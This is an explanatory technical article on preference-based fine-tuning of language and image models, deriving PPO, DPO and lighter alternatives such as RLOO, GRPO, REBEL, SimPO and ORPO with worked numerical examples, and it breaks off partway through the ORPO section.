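# PPO, DPO and simpler preference-based fine-tuning: compute cost and benchmark results for language and image generation

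## How PPO and DPO learn from preferences

Preference fine-tuning adjusts a language model or an image generator using comparisons, in which a person or another model marks one output as better than another for the same prompt. It usually comes late in training. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, then learns to imitate good example answers, and only then learns from comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

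The two standard methods are proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which the model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards outputs that earn more. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It later became the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, its instruction-following model. DPO, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, turns the comparisons into an ordinary loss function and uses no reinforcement learning. Both methods can start from the same comparisons and in theory pursue the same goal, but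 they differ greatly in what has to run during training.

### Policies, pairs and reward models

The model under training is the *policy*, a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. A language model builds its answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ one token at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and nearly everything below uses log-probabilities. DPO relies on the fact that anyone with the weights can compute the log-probability of any answer, including one the model would almost never write.

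PPO and DPO start from a model trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT uses prompts paired with good answers and minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which raises the probability of each token in those answers. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, show that this is equivalent to minimising a KL divergence between the expert's distribution and the model's. This divergence is the average log-ratio of the two distributions' probabilities, and it is zero only when they are identical. Because SFT trains only on good examples, it cannot mark an answer as bad.

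A *preference pair* adds that information. It consists of a prompt $x$, an answer $y_w$ that the labeller preferred, and an answer $y_l$ that the labeller rejected. In the textbook pipeline, the SFT model writes both answers and a person picks one.

To learn from such picks, one needs an assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$, and the probability that a labeller prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

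$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}+e^{r^*(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a coin flip, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The same formula comes out if labellers perceive each score with random noise of a certain shape (Gumbel noise) and choose whichever seems higher, a derivation that Zeng and colleagues take from the economics of consumer choice.

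The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. The DPO derivation relies on this property.

The model also cannot represent circular preferences, which a group can produce even when each person in it is consistent. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, one labeller ranks three answers 3, 1, 2 from best to worst, another ranks them 2, 3, 1, and a third ranks them 1, 2, 3. Two out of three then prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two out of three prefer 2 to 3, and two out of three prefer 3 to 1. No set of scores fits all three majorities. PPO in its usual form and DPO both assume that such scores exist, so this limitation gives no reason to choose one over the other.

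A *reward model* is a network that estimates the hidden scores. The common construction takes the SFT model, adds a final layer that outputs a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(m_\phi)\big]$$

Here $m_\phi$ is the preferred answer's score $r_\phi(x,y_w)$ minus the rejected answer's score $r_\phi(x,y_l)$, and the average runs over all the preference pairs. This is binary classification. The loss is small when the winner outscores the loser by a wide margin and large when the order is wrong. Once trained, the reward model can score any answer to any prompt, including prompts no labeller saw, though those scores may not be reliable.

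### The objective that both methods share

With a reward model in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model.

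Without the penalty, a policy trained for long enough tends to produce text that the reward model overrates, because the reward model is an estimate fitted on a limited range of answers. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since an unrestrained policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalized relative to reward. The PPO runs in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05, reduced to 0.0325 with 70-billion-parameter reward models. The lower value helped those runs but not runs with smaller reward models, which fits the idea that a better reward model is harder to exploit.

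Ordinary gradient descent cannot maximise this objective directly, because the model samples each answer as a sequence of discrete tokens and gradients cannot pass through the sampling. Reinforcement learning is the standard solution, and DPO is an alternative.

### One PPO iteration

Each PPO iteration begins with *generation*, in which the policy writes an answer, called a *rollout*, to each prompt in a batch. The prompts need no preference labels. The program also stores the probability that the policy gave each token when generating it.

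In the next step, *scoring*, the reward model gives each finished answer one number, which PPO credits to the last token. In the InstructGPT recipe, every token also receives a KL penalty, $-\beta\,[\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})]$, so a token that is less likely under the reference model than under the policy lowers the total reward even when the final score is high.

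One score for a whole answer doesn't show which tokens earned it. PPO handles this with a *critic* (or value network), which reads the prompt and the tokens so far and predicts the reward still to come, $V(s_t)$. Comparing successive predictions gives a surprise at each token:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. The *advantage* $\hat A_t$, an estimate of how much better the token turned out than expected, adds up the surprises from $t$ onwards with shrinking weights: $\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$

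For example, suppose a three-token answer gets a final score of 1.0, and the critic predicted 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 before the three tokens. With $\gamma=1$ and no KL penalty, the surprises are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. If $\lambda=0$, these are also the advantages, so the middle token gets the most credit. If $\lambda=1$, the advantages are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the final score minus each prediction. Raising $\lambda$ makes the advantages depend less on the critic, which may be wrong, and more on the actual outcome, which is noisy.

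Then comes the update. For every token PPO forms the *probability ratio* between the policy as it now stands and the policy that wrote the batch:

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The ratio starts at 1. Multiplying it by the advantage gives a quantity to push upwards, and pushing without restraint is what breaks training. Schulman and colleagues therefore *clip* the ratio and maximise

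$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy wrote it and has 0.13 now, a ratio of 1.3. If its advantage is $+1$, the unclipped term is 1.3 and the clipped term 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, a constant, so the gradient vanishes and the token gets no further push. If the advantage is $-1$, the terms are $-1.3$ and $-1.2$, the minimum is $-1.3$, and the gradient survives to pull the probability back down. Taking the minimum thus removes the incentive to go further in a direction that already looks good, and leaves intact the incentive to undo a mistake.

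The optimiser makes several passes over the same batch with this objective while the critic trains on the squared error of its predictions. The program then discards the rollouts and the loop starts again. The main purpose of clipping is to allow several passes over each batch, because older policy-gradient methods made only one update per sample. The 2017 experiments covered seven simulated robot tasks, scored on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best setting with a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged $-0.39$.

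Those were networks with two layers of 64 units, and what works there need not carry over to a language model. It is also easy to confuse the two restraints in RLHF. Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that wrote the current batch, and it resets at every iteration. The KL penalty limits the drift from the frozen reference model over the whole run. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, argue that the KL penalty makes clipping unnecessary for fine-tuning, and they object that PPO has to hold four large models in memory at once:

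| Model | What it does in PPO | Do its weights change during PPO? | Does DPO use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the rollouts; the model one wants at the end | Yes | Yes |
| Reference model | Anchors the KL penalty | No | Yes |
| Reward model | Scores finished answers | No | No |
| Critic | Predicts future reward, so that credit reaches single tokens | Yes | No |

The critic is usually as large as the reward model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, it also starts from the reward model's weights, a practice that dates back to InstructGPT.

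### How DPO does without a reward model

DPO begins with the same objective and solves it on paper. Fix a prompt and a reward function $r$. Maximising the expected reward minus the KL penalty is the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big]$$

Now define a new distribution that multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the reward:

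$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The *partition function* $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition turns the quantity above into $\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]-\log Z(x)$. The $\log Z(x)$ term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, in closed form.

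If the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each and their rewards are 1 and 0, the optimal policy under this formula gives them 73% and 27% with $\beta=1$. With $\beta=0.1$, the better answer is about 22,000 times as likely as the other, so the policy produces it almost always. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the optimal policy does too, whatever the answer's reward.

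Nobody can use the formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Llama 3, Meta's language model, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which makes roughly $10^{510}$ answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues instead run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

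The troublesome term is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a preference pair share a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between their rewards. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels $\beta\log Z(x)$ exactly:

$$p^*(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

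Everything on the right is now computable. It remains to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and to choose the weights that make the observed preferences most likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

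This is the reward-model loss with $r_\phi(x,y)$ replaced by $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, the *implicit reward*, so training the policy also fits the reward. In theory, the replacement loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability, any reward function can be written in this form after adding a term that depends only on the prompt, which changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy.

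The equivalence is weaker in practice. As Zeng and colleagues explain, the final substitution drops the requirement that the policy be optimal for some learned reward, and a finite set of pairs doesn't determine how the policy behaves on all other answers. DPO can therefore produce policies that the KL-penalised objective would rule out.

### One pair, worked through

The gradient of the loss shows what a training step does. For one pair it is

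$$-\beta\;\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

A step against this gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger when the rejected answer has the higher implicit reward.

Suppose $\beta=0.1$, the default in the DPO paper, and training has so far raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3, relative to the reference model. The preferred answer is then about 7 times as likely as it was, and the rejected answer about a twentieth as likely. The implicit rewards are $0.1\times2=0.2$ and $0.1\times(-3)=-0.3$, so the margin between them is 0.5. This margin implies a probability of $\sigma(0.5)\approx0.62$ that the labeller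 prefers the preferred answer to the rejected one. The loss is $-\log 0.62\approx0.47$, and the gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.5)\approx0.38$.

At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model, the margin is 0, the loss 0.69 and the weight 0.5. So after a seemingly large shift in probabilities, the pair still has three-quarters of its initial weight. The gap in log-probability changes would have to grow from 5 to about 29 for the weight to fall to 0.05. With $\beta=0.5$, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same shift gives a margin of 2.5 and a weight of 0.08, so little of the pair's initial effect remains. A higher $\beta$ therefore restrains drift in DPO by reducing each pair's weight after a smaller shift.

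The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in log-probability. If the preferred answer's log-probability had fallen by 3 and the rejected answer's by 8, the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss 0.47, even though the preferred answer would have become less likely.

Without the weight, the model can degenerate. Rafailov and colleagues tried a cruder, unweighted loss that simply raises the likelihood of preferred answers and lowers that of the others. On summarisation, the resulting model produced strings of the word "when". The DPO loss takes about half a dozen lines of PyTorch code.

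### Online and offline training

PPO is an *online* method because it trains on outputs that the current policy generates during training. DPO in its original form is *offline* because it trains on a fixed set of preference pairs collected before training starts.

PPO needs more compute than offline DPO mainly because it generates new answers at every iteration. A language model has to generate an answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it, but it can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing answer in parallel. PPO also has to run a reward model and train a critic, while offline DPO only computes token probabilities for existing answers.

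That saving may reduce quality. The pairs contain answers from whichever model produced them. As training changes the policy, its answers look less and less like those in the dataset, and no label covers the new ones. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) lists this distribution shift as a weakness of offline data, along with the risk of reinforcing undesirable behavior from the model that wrote the answers. Rafailov and colleagues try to limit the mismatch by using the SFT model that generated the pairs as the reference or, if that model is unavailable, one fine-tuned on the preferred answers. PPO avoids this form of mismatch. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) stress that PPO can learn from prompts without any labels and that its KL penalty applies to the new answers. However, PPO depends on the reward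 model to score those answers correctly.

The DPO loss can also be applied to newly generated data. In the simplest online version, the current policy generates a batch of answers, a reward model usually labels the pairs, the DPO loss updates the policy, and the cycle repeats. Online DPO therefore needs generation during training and usually a reward model, as PPO does, and omits only PPO's critic. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places it midway between training on offline pairs and full reinforcement learning, and notes that the policy still learns only from answers it can produce.

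How much fresh data helps is not fully settled. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, reports a clear advantage for online methods. Its experiments tested whether offline data covers too few kinds of answer or is of poor quality, but neither fully explained the gap on its own. Offline training also made policies better at telling which of two answers was preferred but worse at writing good ones, while online training did the reverse. The paper takes this as evidence that sampling from the current policy is the key factor.

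Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, found in controlled experiments that a key part of the gain from iterative DPO came from the explicit preference model that supplies the labels. If that is right, offline training can provide some of the same benefit. Zhang's method trains such a model first, then distils its preference predictions into the policy.

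Online DPO did worse than offline DPO in *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages. Offline DPO rose to about 0.6 above the baseline by step 200 and held there, while online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and varied much more. *CroCo* attributes the gap to the reward model's biases feeding back into online training and growing. That is plausible, but a single comparison with one reward model can't establish it. The result still fits the worry behind the KL penalty that fresh data helps only as far as the reward model can judge it.

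PPO and offline DPO differ in both their loss and the source of their data, so a better result for PPO may come more from the fresh rollouts than from the algorithm. Only a run of online DPO with the same reward model can separate the two effects.

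## Simpler methods and the parts they leave out

PPO holds four large models in memory, so researchers seeking lighter methods have asked which of these are necessary to fine-tune a pretrained language model. None of the methods below trains a critic. They differ in whether they generate new outputs during training, whether they need a score for each output, and whether they need a frozen reference model.

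| Method | New outputs during training? | Scorer (reward model or rule)? | Reference model? | What enters the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Yes | Yes | Usually, for a KL penalty | Reward minus a baseline |
| RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) | Yes, several per prompt | Yes | Usually, for a KL penalty | Reward minus the mean of the other outputs |
| GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) | Yes, several per prompt | Yes | Usually, for a KL penalty | Reward centred and scaled within the group |
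| Iterative DPO | Yes | Usually | Yes | Which of two outputs is better |
| REBEL (regression to relative reward) | Yes | Yes | Only for a KL penalty | Reward gap between two outputs |
| SimPO (simple preference optimisation) | No | No | No | Which of two outputs is better |
| ORPO (odds-ratio preference optimisation) | No | No | No | Which of two outputs is better |
| KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) | No | No | Yes | A good or bad label on one output |
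| Best-of-N | No training | Yes, at every use | No | No loss |

The same example illustrates each method. The policy generates four outputs for one prompt, and the reward model scores them 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.0. The example ignores the KL penalty to keep the arithmetic short.

### REINFORCE and RLOO

REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992, is much older than PPO. PPO treats each token as a separate decision. But a reward model scores only finished answers, so Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, treat the whole answer as one decision. REINFORCE then follows the gradient

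$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad R(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $b$ is a *baseline*. Each step raises the log-probability of answers whose reward beats the baseline and lowers that of the rest, in proportion to the difference.

With $b=0$, the four outputs get weights of 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.0, so a step pushes up the probability of the poor third output along with that of the good first one. The better outputs gain on the worse ones only on average, over many samples. Subtracting a baseline reduces this noise without changing the average gradient, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the output. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (Cai, 2025) gives the short proof. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the baseline contributes $b$ times the gradient of the total probability, which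 is zero because the total probability is always 1.

The baseline that takes the least compute is a running average of all rewards so far. If that average is 0.5, the weights become 0.5, $-0.1$, $-0.3$ and $-0.5$. The average is the same for every prompt, so on an easy prompt where every output scores above 0.8, a step still raises the probability of all of them, including the worst.

PPO uses a critic to reduce this kind of noise. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can do without it, because a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few plausible next tokens and its gradients vary much less than those of a network with random weights. They tested this in PPO with 7-billion-parameter Llama models and Anthropic's dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness. The training reward was highest at $\lambda=1$, where the advantages rely least on the critic, and fell steadily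 as $\lambda$ dropped to 0. Turning off clipping made no meaningful difference, and clipping had applied less than 5% of the time. However, a policy can raise its training reward by exploiting the reward model. The run with $\lambda=1$ also still subtracted a learned baseline, so the experiment is better evidence against using the critic to assign credit to individual tokens than against using a good baseline.

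RLOO gets a good baseline without a network. It samples $k$ outputs per prompt and compares each with the mean reward of the other $k-1$:

$$\hat A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

In the example, the last three outputs have an average reward of 0.2, so the first gets an advantage of 0.80. The second output's reward equals the average of the other three, so its advantage is 0.00. The third and fourth have advantages of about $-0.27$ and $-0.53$. Cai's proof still applies because each output's baseline excludes its own reward, and the baseline now reflects how hard the prompt is.

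Sampling several answers per prompt slows online training, because sampling is its slow part. It also means that a batch with a fixed number of outputs covers fewer prompts. Cai also describes ReMax, a variant that needs only one extra answer per prompt. Its baseline is the reward of the answer that the policy writes when it always picks the most likely next token.

### GRPO

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO as a variant of PPO for mathematical reasoning. It keeps PPO's clipped probability ratio and replaces the critic with the statistics of a group of $G$ outputs to the same prompt:

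$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of output $i$ gets the same advantage, and the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

GRPO includes the KL penalty in the loss, whereas InstructGPT's version of PPO subtracts it from the reward. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the critic that GRPO drops is typically as large as the policy, so dropping it saves considerable memory.

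The example's rewards have a mean of 0.4 and a population standard deviation of about 0.37:

| Output | Reward | REINFORCE weight (running average 0.5) | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.4 | $-0.10$ | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.2 | $-0.30$ | $-0.27$ | $-0.53$ |
| 4 | 0.0 | $-0.50$ | $-0.53$ | $-1.07$ |

GRPO's advantages are double RLOO's here. Within any one prompt, the two methods' advantages differ only by a constant factor, so the choice between them affects only how much influence each prompt has relative to the others. If all four rewards had been ten times smaller, RLOO's advantages would also have been ten times smaller, while GRPO's would have stayed the same. GRPO therefore gives a prompt whose outputs receive nearly equal rewards as much influence as one whose rewards differ widely. If small differences in reward are mostly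 errors of the reward model, GRPO magnifies those errors.

The factor $1/|y_i|$ also spreads an output's advantage over its tokens, with the side effect that each token of a bad 1,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each token of an equally bad 100-token answer gets.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that this happens whenever all or none of the samples solve a problem, which leaves only the KL term to move the weights. A policy that solves a problem 90% of the time will solve it in all four samples in about 66% of groups of four. The paper's remedy is to collect samples with nonzero advantages in a buffer and update the policy only when the buffer is full. This avoids wasted updates, but generating the discarded samples still takes compute.

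The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that people often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO or REINFORCE, because an output's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other outputs for the same prompt. Generating the extra samples can use up some of the memory GRPO saves. But Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, used four samples per prompt on mathematics problems and set the KL penalty to zero.

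GRPO is now often used with *verifiable rewards*, where a rule or test scores the output. DeepSeek's reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case. Zeng and colleagues describe a reproduction of it in which an output earns 1 for the right format or $-1$ for the wrong one, plus 2 for a correct answer, $-1.5$ for a wrong answer and $-2$ for a missing or unreadable one. No person or model expresses a preference in this process, so the results aren't evidence about learning from preference data. A checker also leaves out much of what people care about. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained on rule-based rewards alone, mixed languages in its answers, and DeepSeek added stages of supervised and preference-based training to fix this.

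GRPO can take its scores from a reward model or from a rule. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, applied GRPO to preference data through a reward model. GRPO can do without a reward model only when a rule supplies the score. Zeng and colleagues say in passing that it doesn't need one, but their own pseudocode includes one.

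### Iterative DPO and REBEL

Iterative DPO, also called online DPO, omits PPO's critic and clipping and does not use the size of the reward. The first two outputs in the example have rewards of 1.0 and 0.4, but the loss uses only the label that the first is better. The label would be the same if the rewards were 0.41 and 0.40. Because the logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows, training on a pair with a fixed label keeps pushing its outputs apart, though more and more weakly.

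Some training that counts as offline does iterative DPO's sampling step once, in advance. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) had an instruction-tuned model write five answers to each prompt, scored them with a ranking model and kept the best and worst as a pair. The policy generates nothing during training, but the pairs fit the starting model much better than an old dataset would, and creating them still requires a ranking model.

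REBEL keeps the size of the reward gap. Gao and colleagues start each iteration $t$ from the current policy $\pi_t$ and look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_t\big]$$

This is the RLHF objective with $\pi_t$ in place of the frozen reference model and $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$. It therefore has the same kind of closed-form solution:

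$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

As in DPO, one solves for the reward and subtracts the reward of a second output $y'$, which cancels $Z(x)$:

$$r(x,y)-r(x,y')=\frac1\eta\Big(\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\Big)$$

DPO would now put the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry model, because it has only labels to fit. REBEL has a score for both outputs, so the left-hand side is a known number. A network can't satisfy the equation exactly for every prompt and pair, and Gao and colleagues minimise the squared difference between the two sides:

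$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{REBEL}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac1\eta\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\Big)-\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

This is ordinary least-squares regression. The target is the reward gap between two outputs, and the prediction is how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of one than of the other.

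For the first two outputs, the target is 0.6. At the start of the iteration the policy equals $\pi_t$, so the prediction is 0 and the squared error is 0.36. With $\eta=1$, the error reaches zero when the ratio of the first output's probability to the second's has grown by a factor of $e^{0.6}\approx1.8$. If training overshoots and the prediction reaches 0.9, the gradient changes sign and training lowers the prediction toward 0.6. If the rewards were 0.41 and 0.40, the target would be 0.01 and the policy would hardly change.

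REBEL's first gradient step is proportional to RLOO's with $k=2$ when the current policy has generated both outputs. The two methods differ on further steps with the same pair, where REBEL's updates shrink as it approaches its target. Another DPO variant, IPO, also uses a squared loss, but it regresses every pair towards the same constant because offline pairs don't include reward gaps.

The KL term in REBEL limits how far the policy moves in each iteration, as clipping is meant to do in PPO. Gao and colleagues object that clipping wastes samples by zeroing their gradients and doesn't guarantee that the new policy stays close to the old one. But REBEL's KL term is measured against the previous iteration's policy, so it doesn't keep the policy close to the starting model over many iterations. That requires adding a KL penalty to the reward, which again requires the frozen reference model.

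Gao and colleagues prove that a perfect regression would give the optimal policy at every iteration. For imperfect regressions, their guarantee extends only to policies that the collected data cover, and it assumes that training solves each regression well. They expect this assumption to hold because language models are flexible enough to fit the targets, which is a reasonable argument but not part of the proof. REBEL also relies more on the reward model than iterative DPO does. If the reward model ranks outputs correctly but misjudges the differences in reward between them, REBEL trains on wrong targets, while the labels for iterative DPO are still correct.

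### SimPO and ORPO

Offline DPO already runs without a critic, a reward model or any generation, so the frozen reference model is the next thing to remove. Of the 20 losses in Li's taxonomy of DPO variants, only four do without it. SimPO, from Meng and colleagues, is one of them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)\Big]$$

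The implicit reward is the average log-probability per token under the policy alone, and the preferred answer's reward has to exceed the rejected answer's by a margin $\gamma$. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5.

The main argument for SimPO is that DPO trains a ratio to the reference model, while text generation depends only on the policy's own probabilities. After DPO training, the policy gave the preferred answer a higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO uses the average because a longer answer nearly always has a lower total. Suppose a preferred answer has 200 tokens and a total log-probability of $-160$, while a rejected answer has 100 tokens and a total of $-100$. The rejected answer has the higher total, but its average is $-1.0$, below the preferred answer's $-0.8$. With $\beta=2$, the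 reward gap is 0.4. This is 0.1 short of a target margin of $\gamma=0.5$, and the loss is 0.74.

SimPO's loss has no KL term to keep the model close to the starting model. Meng and colleagues rely instead on a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of pretrained models to prevent damage. They report that the KL divergence stayed low in their runs.

*Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) objects that SimPO widens the margin without controlling either probability, so the preferred answer can become less likely. The same can happen in DPO, despite its reference model. The reference model gives each pair its own baseline, so the pair's weight starts at 0.5 and then depends on how far the policy has moved. In SimPO, the weight depends on how likely the two answers are now, so a pair that the starting model ranks badly wrong keeps a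 large weight however far training has already shifted it.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) raises a related worry about overconfidence. Because of the margin, training keeps widening the gap after the preferred answer is already the likelier one, whether or not that answer is true. The target is a lead of $\gamma/\beta$ in average log-probability. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$, this is 0.25 per token, or 50 in total for two answers of 200 tokens. At that lead the gradient weight is still 0.5, and it fades only gradually as the gap grows. The formula alone does not determine how serious the problem is, because the gap reached in a real run also depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

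Dropping the reference model also saves less than dropping PPO's critic, because with a fixed dataset one can compute the reference log-probabilities once, store them and unload the model before training begins.

ORPO removes the separate SFT stage as well as the reference model. Let $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the exponential of the average log-probability per token. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

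The first term is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer. The second compares the odds of the two answers, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If $p_\theta$ is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1.0 and 0.67, $\sigma$ returns 0.6, and the loss is $0.69+0.51\lambda$.

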